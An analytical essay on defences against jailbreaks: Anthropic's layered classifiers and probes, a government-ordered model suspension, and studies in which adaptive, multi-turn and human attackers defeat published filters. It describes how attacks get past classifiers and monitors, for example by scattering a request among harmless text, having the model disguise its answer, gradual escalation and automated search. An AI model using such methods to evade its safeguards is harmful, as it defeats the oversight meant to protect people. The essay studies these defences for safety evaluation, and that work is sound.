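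Reviewing an account's past conversations requires storing them, which reduces users' privacy. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy carries "real costs" with customers.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are named after their constitution, a plain-language list of rules describing what is forbidden and what is allowed. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid purifying restricted chemicals but allow explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues then add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak styles, including multi-turn ones, and train one classifier to screen the user's input and another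 to screen the chatbot's output.

They tested a prototype with a bug bounty, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. Their methods included role-play and gradual escalation over several turns. Apart from the case caused by the 128-token error, no reported jailbreak produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

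The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of what a usable system could achieve. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller, less strict classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. These raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. With the classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them.

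The 0.38% figure covers only one type of weapon. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider constitution used in the bug bounty, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. At a million conversations a day, these rates would produce 3,800 and 17,400 refusals respectively.

### The successor, with a probe in front

Further testing exposed weaknesses in using separate classifiers for input and output. An attacker could scatter a request among harmless material so that the input classifier missed it, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't interpret it. These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

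Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. To reduce the computation required, they first put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier, then replaced the smaller one with a linear probe, which scores activations that the chatbot has already computed.

In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

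| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade formula explains most of the final saving. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, screening with the small classifier first takes about 0.43 on average, made up of about 0.33 for the small classifier and 0.10 for the 10% of traffic it passes on. Screening with the probe instead takes about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much, because the probe uses almost no compute and passes on only 5.5% of traffic.

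Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is difficult because a harmful answer may begin innocently. If the training data labels every token of that answer as harmful, the probe learns to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give each position t a weight based on its average score z:

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

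With τ set to 1, a position that scores 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. The penalty is almost zero when the probe treats an innocent opening as innocent, but large when it raises a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer. In use, the system keeps a running average of the scores, so one odd token is less likely to interrupt an answer.

When the probe passes an exchange to the classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The probe and the classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, so they are less likely to miss the same attacks. However, the probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

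The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a trial where the system scored exchanges without acting on them. It is fairer to compare this rate with the 0.073% for the paper's own version of the older design than with the 0.38% from the earlier work, which is the comparison the paper makes. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates, so the probe's main benefit is that it reduces computation.

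A refusal rate of 0.05% also doesn't show that most refusals were correct. Attacks that seek weapons information are presumably much rarer than one conversation in a thousand. If a million conversations included ten attacks and the system caught nine, only about 2% of its 500 refusals would be real attacks, though it would still turn away very few honest users.

The evidence that the final system is harder to jailbreak is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but they would be expected to find only about 1.7 if the system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade before it. In about 1,736 hours of work, they found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The bug bounty for the earlier cascade had produced none either, but experts outside the programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

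### Mostly harm classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are harm classifiers, not anomaly detectors, because they learn from labelled examples what content to block. This includes the probe, even though it reads the model's activations. OpenAI's first-stage biology check is a topic classifier, so it isn't anomaly detection either. OpenAI also lists hash-matching and blocklists among its safeguards, which recognise known material.

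Account-level monitoring may come closer to anomaly detection. Anthropic describes part of its monitoring as retrospective analysis of misuse patterns, which could cover both known kinds of abuse and unusual behaviour. Self-correction is even harder to find. Fable 5's classifiers block a request or send it to another model, and no critic rewrites the draft. Cost and delay are probably part of the reason. Providers can also test a defence against a definite list of forbidden content, but they have no equally definite standard for what counts as "unusual".

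A harm classifier can work without considering the user's story when the content is forbidden to everyone. But the exchange classifier's input includes the persuasive text, which could in principle bias its output.

Slow changes over a long conversation are harder to define in a constitution. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that content filters catch some openly harmful replies but are relatively insensitive to early warning signs, such as a chatbot and a user gradually reinforcing each other's beliefs. In 300 simulated ten-turn conversations, with GPT-4o mini playing both parts, each side's paranoia increased the other's. The researchers had assigned the personas, so this shows that the effect can happen, but not how often it does. This weakness matters less for weapons instructions, because the forbidden content has to appear at some point.

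### Why the US government had Fable 5 suspended

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

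The order was an export control on national-security grounds. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A jailbreak therefore seems to have prompted the suspension, but the detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

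Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company did not report that the method relied on social pressure, but the case raises the same difficulty as a persuasive claim of authority, because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The discovery of one narrow jailbreak had led to a suspension of nearly three weeks. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also caused more refusals of honest requests during routine coding and debugging.

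Anthropic had already chosen to accept a high false positive rate. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that under 5% of traffic fell back to the weaker model. That could still be up to 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate in the Sonnet 4.5 trial, although a fallback disrupts the user less than a refusal.

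Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but those on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

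Newer models show the same trade-off. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered in 5% of cases on one benchmark, down from 42%. An average over all traffic can hide rates like these, which affect people doing specialised work.

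The suspension also led Anthropic to propose a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use or find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably rate at or near the bottom. A persuasion-based jailbreak could score highly for ease of use, since it needs no technical skill.

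### Checking who the user is

According to Anthropic's description of its cybersecurity safeguards, the difference between legitimate and harmful work is often who is doing it and with what authorisation, which a classifier can't detect from a message. Fable 5 therefore blocks tasks such as exploit development for everyone until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

Providers are starting to check credentials outside the conversation. Anthropic's verification programme gives life-science professionals more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Before the release, OpenAI said it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and had added monitoring that can stop potentially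 unauthorised activity.

Credential checks like these make false claims of authority much less useful, because a claim typed into the chat no longer gives the user extra access. They can also reduce false alarms for the professionals most affected by them. But they work only for people who have credentials and are willing to have them verified. A nurse with a question about overdose thresholds is unlikely to apply for verified access before asking it.

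## How well do these defences hold against an attacker who adapts over many turns?

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that already existed when the researchers built the defence. Such a test can make a weak defence look strong. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 known jailbreaks, for an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who tries all 100 will find the one that works and can reuse it until the provider blocks it. The 1% rate is an average over old attacks, so it doesn't measure how well an attacker can do by choosing the best one or writing new ones.

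Developers often tune a defence on known attacks as well, so it may recognise little beyond the style of those attacks. This is a concern with the tuned summariser of Zeng and colleagues. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers who defended image classifiers learned about this problem years ago, when simple variants of known attacks kept breaking published defences. They also think defences for language models now get weaker tests than defences for image classifiers did a decade earlier.

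### What an adaptive test has to specify

The result of an adaptive test means little unless the researchers state what the attacker could see, how much the attacker could try and who judged success.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. An attacker with full access can see the model's internal numbers and gradients, one with partial access sees the probabilities behind each answer, and one with the least access sees only the finished text, as an ordinary chatbot user does. Whatever the level of access, security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once its design leaks. That assumption is reasonable for a monitor whose developers have published a paper about it.

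How well these defences hold also depends on the feedback the attacker gets. An attacker who sees the monitor's score after each message can tell whether a small change helped, while one who sees only a refusal learns much less.

A test should state how many attempts, turns, hours of work and accounts the attacker is allowed. Sending 20 messages in one conversation lets an attacker build on small concessions, whereas opening 20 separate conversations lets them start over 20 times. The test should also state whether the attacker can use what they learn in one conversation in the next.

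Choosing a judge is difficult because an automated attacker that learns from a score can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked successful attacks by hand. Hong and colleagues found that the judge supplied with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, can give different verdicts on the same answer when the description of the harmful behaviour changes.

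In a conversation, the judge has to read all the replies together, since each may contain only part of the prohibited content. The judge should also be a different model from the critic in the defence. Otherwise, any harmful reply that the critic misses could also count as safe in the results.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

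1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Attempts | If q = 2% | If q = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 35 | 51% | 7% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |

Making each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed has about the same effect as allowing a tenth as many attempts. A defence that blocks 98% of attempts can therefore work well against someone who tries once but poorly against an attacker who keeps trying.

The results for TRACE, the model trained to assess each conversation for manipulation, allow a rough check of the formula. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against it on 11.7% of goals within three attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would imply a success rate of about 4% per attempt and 34% within ten. The measured rate within ten was 38.3%, but with only 120 goals the difference could easily be chance.

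Attempts are often not independent. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 87% of requests would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If half of all requests have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed, the average chance is still 2%, but only 49% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from refusals increases the success rate, because the chance per attempt rises as the attempts continue.

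A daily limit delays a patient attacker without stopping one, since ten attempts a day add up to 100 in ten days. Account bans do more. Let b be the probability that a failed attempt leads to a ban. The chance that an account succeeds before the ban is then:

q / (q + (1 − q)b)

With q = 2% and b = 10%, each account has about a 17% chance of success, so the attacker needs six accounts on average. An attacker with ten accounts succeeds 84% of the time. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, and the attacker keeps what they have learned even after a ban.

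A provider that bans users at the first alarm would also ban many honest ones, since false alarms accumulate over a month of conversations. If it waits for a third alarm, the attacker's chance of success per account rises from 17% to 43%.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences and chose, for each one, the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it:

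- Three add instructions to the prompt: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four are separate filters: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time.

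Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten defences were tested against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in other material hijack the chatbot. RPO is the optimised safety text that Hong and colleagues found could backfire. An attacking model trained by trial and error succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

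Those two results are very bad for the defences, but they came from a stronger attacker than a chatbot normally faces. The attacking model's score depended partly on the probabilities the target gave to harmful text, which a chatbot user can't see. It also had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request and improved between sessions. The results show that these defences can be broken, but not how long it would take someone typing into a chat window.

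The more detailed prompt-injection tests used an automated search in which one language model revised the attack text up to 800 times, using feedback from the defended system. The table compares this adaptive attack with a fixed one. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the system still completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
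|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested only with the fixed attack could therefore have reported a perfect record for any defence on this model, even one that did nothing.

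Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness. That matches the results for Gemini but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The search results vary a lot between runs, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. PIGuard helped on both models, but it stopped Gemini from completing nearly half the ordinary tasks. The median successful attack on Gemini took 46 queries with PIGuard, compared with 13 without a defence.

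The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The participants' combined result may still be the relevant one for a provider, because people share jailbreaks that work.

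The success rate per attempt was much lower. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, compared with 0.4% with MELON. By the formula above, an attacker would need about six attempts for an even chance of success without MELON and about 173 with it, even though MELON counts as broken. Other comparisons went the opposite way. For example, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard in place. These rates are only rough measures of difficulty, because participants differed in skill and often submitted shorter versions of attacks that had already worked.

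None of the 12 defences was a self-correction loop or a monitor that follows a conversation, so the study does not directly test the methods in the earlier sections. But it does give good reason to doubt any low attack success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, which is compatible with their results.

### Human attackers over several turns

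In an earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defences on a small Llama 3 model, using 240 HarmBench requests. The testers used an ordinary chat interface and could see only the chatbot's replies. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same request independently. An attack counted as successful only if the tester, a second person and GPT-4o all agreed that it had worked.

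Human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported attack success rates in the single digits. They succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET, a closed system whose developers had reported 0% for several automated attacks. On the three open defences, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

Automated and human tests also ranked the defences differently. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, the method behind Circuit Breakers, but human testers had more success against CYGNET. A provider that chose between them using automated results could have picked the one that was easier for people to jailbreak.

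Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. The 30-minute limit keeps these averages low, and they exclude failed attempts. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks needed more than one turn. But the study had no group of people limited to a single message, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the extra turns and how much from human ingenuity.

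Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 user messages, or about five per conversation. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues evidently used this collection to test gradient detection. Persuasion is only one of many kinds of tactic in the conversations. All four defences changed the model itself, with no filter, monitor or critic around it, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how well those would have performed.

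The testers found specialist knowledge harder to extract. In a separate experiment, they tried to recover biological information from a model trained to forget the subject. After 240 hours, they had beaten the combined automated attacks by 25.6 points on 43 questions, but they succeeded less often than in any of the HarmBench tests. The researchers suspect that an attacker would need expertise in the subject. Persuasive skill may therefore be less useful when the attacker doesn't know which follow-up question to ask.

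Later studies also report that attacks over several turns succeed more often than single-turn attacks, though none repeats the human experiment exactly. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. The paper attributes the gain to gradual steering and to weakening of the model's defences. Repetition alone could explain a gain of that size, because five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

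*MT-JailBench* (2026) supports that suspicion. It separates multi-turn attacks into components and compares them under fixed conditions, which few earlier studies had done. It found that repeated random sampling from a single strategy could work about as well as more elaborate ways of varying the strategy, if the attacker had a strong model to write the messages and a good rule for when to continue or start again.

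*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation by testing the same harmful goals in single-turn and multi-turn formats, with one attempt in each. It finds that goals which rarely succeed in a single message can succeed over several turns. However, the benchmark grouped its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, and this selection could favour the multi-turn format. Conversation probably gives an attacker something beyond extra attempts, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

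Adaptive, multi-turn attacks may no longer need much human labour. The peer-reviewed paper *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) found in experiments that reasoning models can persuade other models over several turns to give harmful answers.

### Measurements of rising effort

A defence that attackers can eventually beat may still be worth having if beating it takes long enough. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's layered classifiers, which testers attacked for more than 1,700 hours without fully defeating them. Cunningham and colleagues also had outside teams, including British and American government testers and the research organisation FAR.AI, attack versions of the system. Testers could still occasionally evade the version that reads the model's internal activations.

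In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart. It found that universal jailbreaks, which are general methods for getting round a model's safety rules, took about 40 times as much expert effort to find in the later model. The time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

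This is progress, but the 40-fold figure applies only to two models and certain categories of malicious request. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. AISI had not listed a second Trends Report by October 26, 2026, so its published reports do not yet show whether the increase has continued.

Protection also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in preventing a few kinds of misuse. Someone who asks about an ordinary illegal drug may face much weaker protection than someone who asks about a pathogen.

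The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that bypassed GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. That is not long for a determined group. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

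The next model, GPT-5.6, had similar problems. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI's system card as reported on the blog of Penligent, a security company. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Hours of expert work are also an unstable measure, because software can automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Even when people find a jailbreak by hand, others can copy it with almost no effort. If it takes 40 hours to find but then circulates for a month, the delay gains the provider little.

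FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money, rather than time, it takes on average to find one universal jailbreak by random search through a pool of known building blocks. It separately counts how many universal jailbreaks an expert can find by combining the blocks deliberately. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, the average cost by random search is c/q. When the search finds no jailbreak for a model, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on this cost. In the simplest case, n attempts that all fail would put the average cost above roughly cn/3, with 95% confidence.

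Reporting this bound after a clean result is more honest than calling the model secure, but the bound applies only to the building blocks in the pool. An attacker with a new idea could succeed while spending much less. The leaderboard also shows that safeguards are uneven across providers, so a result for one company's chatbot is a poor guide to another's.

Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a framework for rating how serious a jailbreak of cybersecurity safeguards is. A shared scale would make it easier to compare six hours of work on one model with six hours on another, because the resulting jailbreaks may differ greatly in what they allow an attacker to do.

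In a case study published on November 23, 2026, AISI argues that the choice of attack policy (the strategy the simulated attacker follows) can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading. A monitor that does well against attackers who escalate quickly might still fail against one who escalates slowly.

### Testing all the parts together

A full test of the defences in the earlier sections would need a persuasive attacker, many turns, adaptation to a monitor and a self-correction loop. None of the experiments described so far combines all four. The closest ones are:

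| Experiment | Persuasive attacker | Many turns | Adapts to the monitor | Self-correction loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Not specifically | No | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Some attacks | Yes | No monitor | No |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | Yes | Ten | No monitor | No |
| Tests of Anthropic's classifiers | Some attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| SafeBehavior against Siege | Builds on small concessions | Three rounds | Only to the replies | Yes |
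| Health-education chatbot | Draws it away from its role | Four replies | Only to the replies | Yes |

SafeBehavior, the loop that rewrites only uncertain drafts, comes closest on prohibited content, but nobody had redesigned Siege to beat it.

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defence that attached a fixed instruction to every incoming message, telling the chatbot to refuse if any earlier message had pushed towards harm. Of 900 messages from an automated persuader, only five obtained an answer with the highest harm score. The average peak score fell from 4.0 to 2.6 out of 5. These results are encouraging for such a simple defence, but they did not measure how the instruction affected honest users, and they describe no attacker that learned over repeated conversations how to get round it.

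An experiment could fill this gap by comparing four versions of one chatbot: one with no added defence, one with a conversation monitor, one with a self-correction loop and one with both. The last version would show whether the self-correction loop catches arguments that the monitor misses or whether the same arguments get past both.

The attackers would include experienced people and automated persuaders, all writing only in fluent everyday language. For each request, an attacker could have 20 conversations of up to 15 messages. Some attackers would see only the chatbot's replies, while others would also get a written description of the monitor and critic. None would see the monitor's scores or the hidden drafts, because ordinary users can't. The attackers would have to adapt separately to each version of the chatbot, since replaying conversations that worked on the undefended version would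 test only a fixed list of attacks.

A comparison group would pursue the same requests with the same budget but without social cues, much like the control prompts in the Wharton experiments. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake the effect of repeated attempts for the effect of persuasion. The test should also include a ban rule, because attackers may become more careful when an alarm can get their account banned.

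Judges who don't know which version they are reading would then decide whether the released replies together contain usable prohibited content. For each successful attack, the researchers would check whether the monitor raised no alarm, the critic approved the draft, or the rewrite kept the harmful part. This would measure the critic's detection rate and the success rate of rewriting, which are the two quantities in the earlier risk formula, on drafts that persuasion produced.

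Nurses, students, novelists and security researchers would ask the same four versions their own questions, in conversations of similar length. This would show how many honest users the defences interrupt and whether the rewritten answers still help them.

The experiment would have to be large. If 300 independent conversations produced no jailbreak, the true success rate could still be about 1% per conversation. At that rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one jailbreak in 100 conversations.
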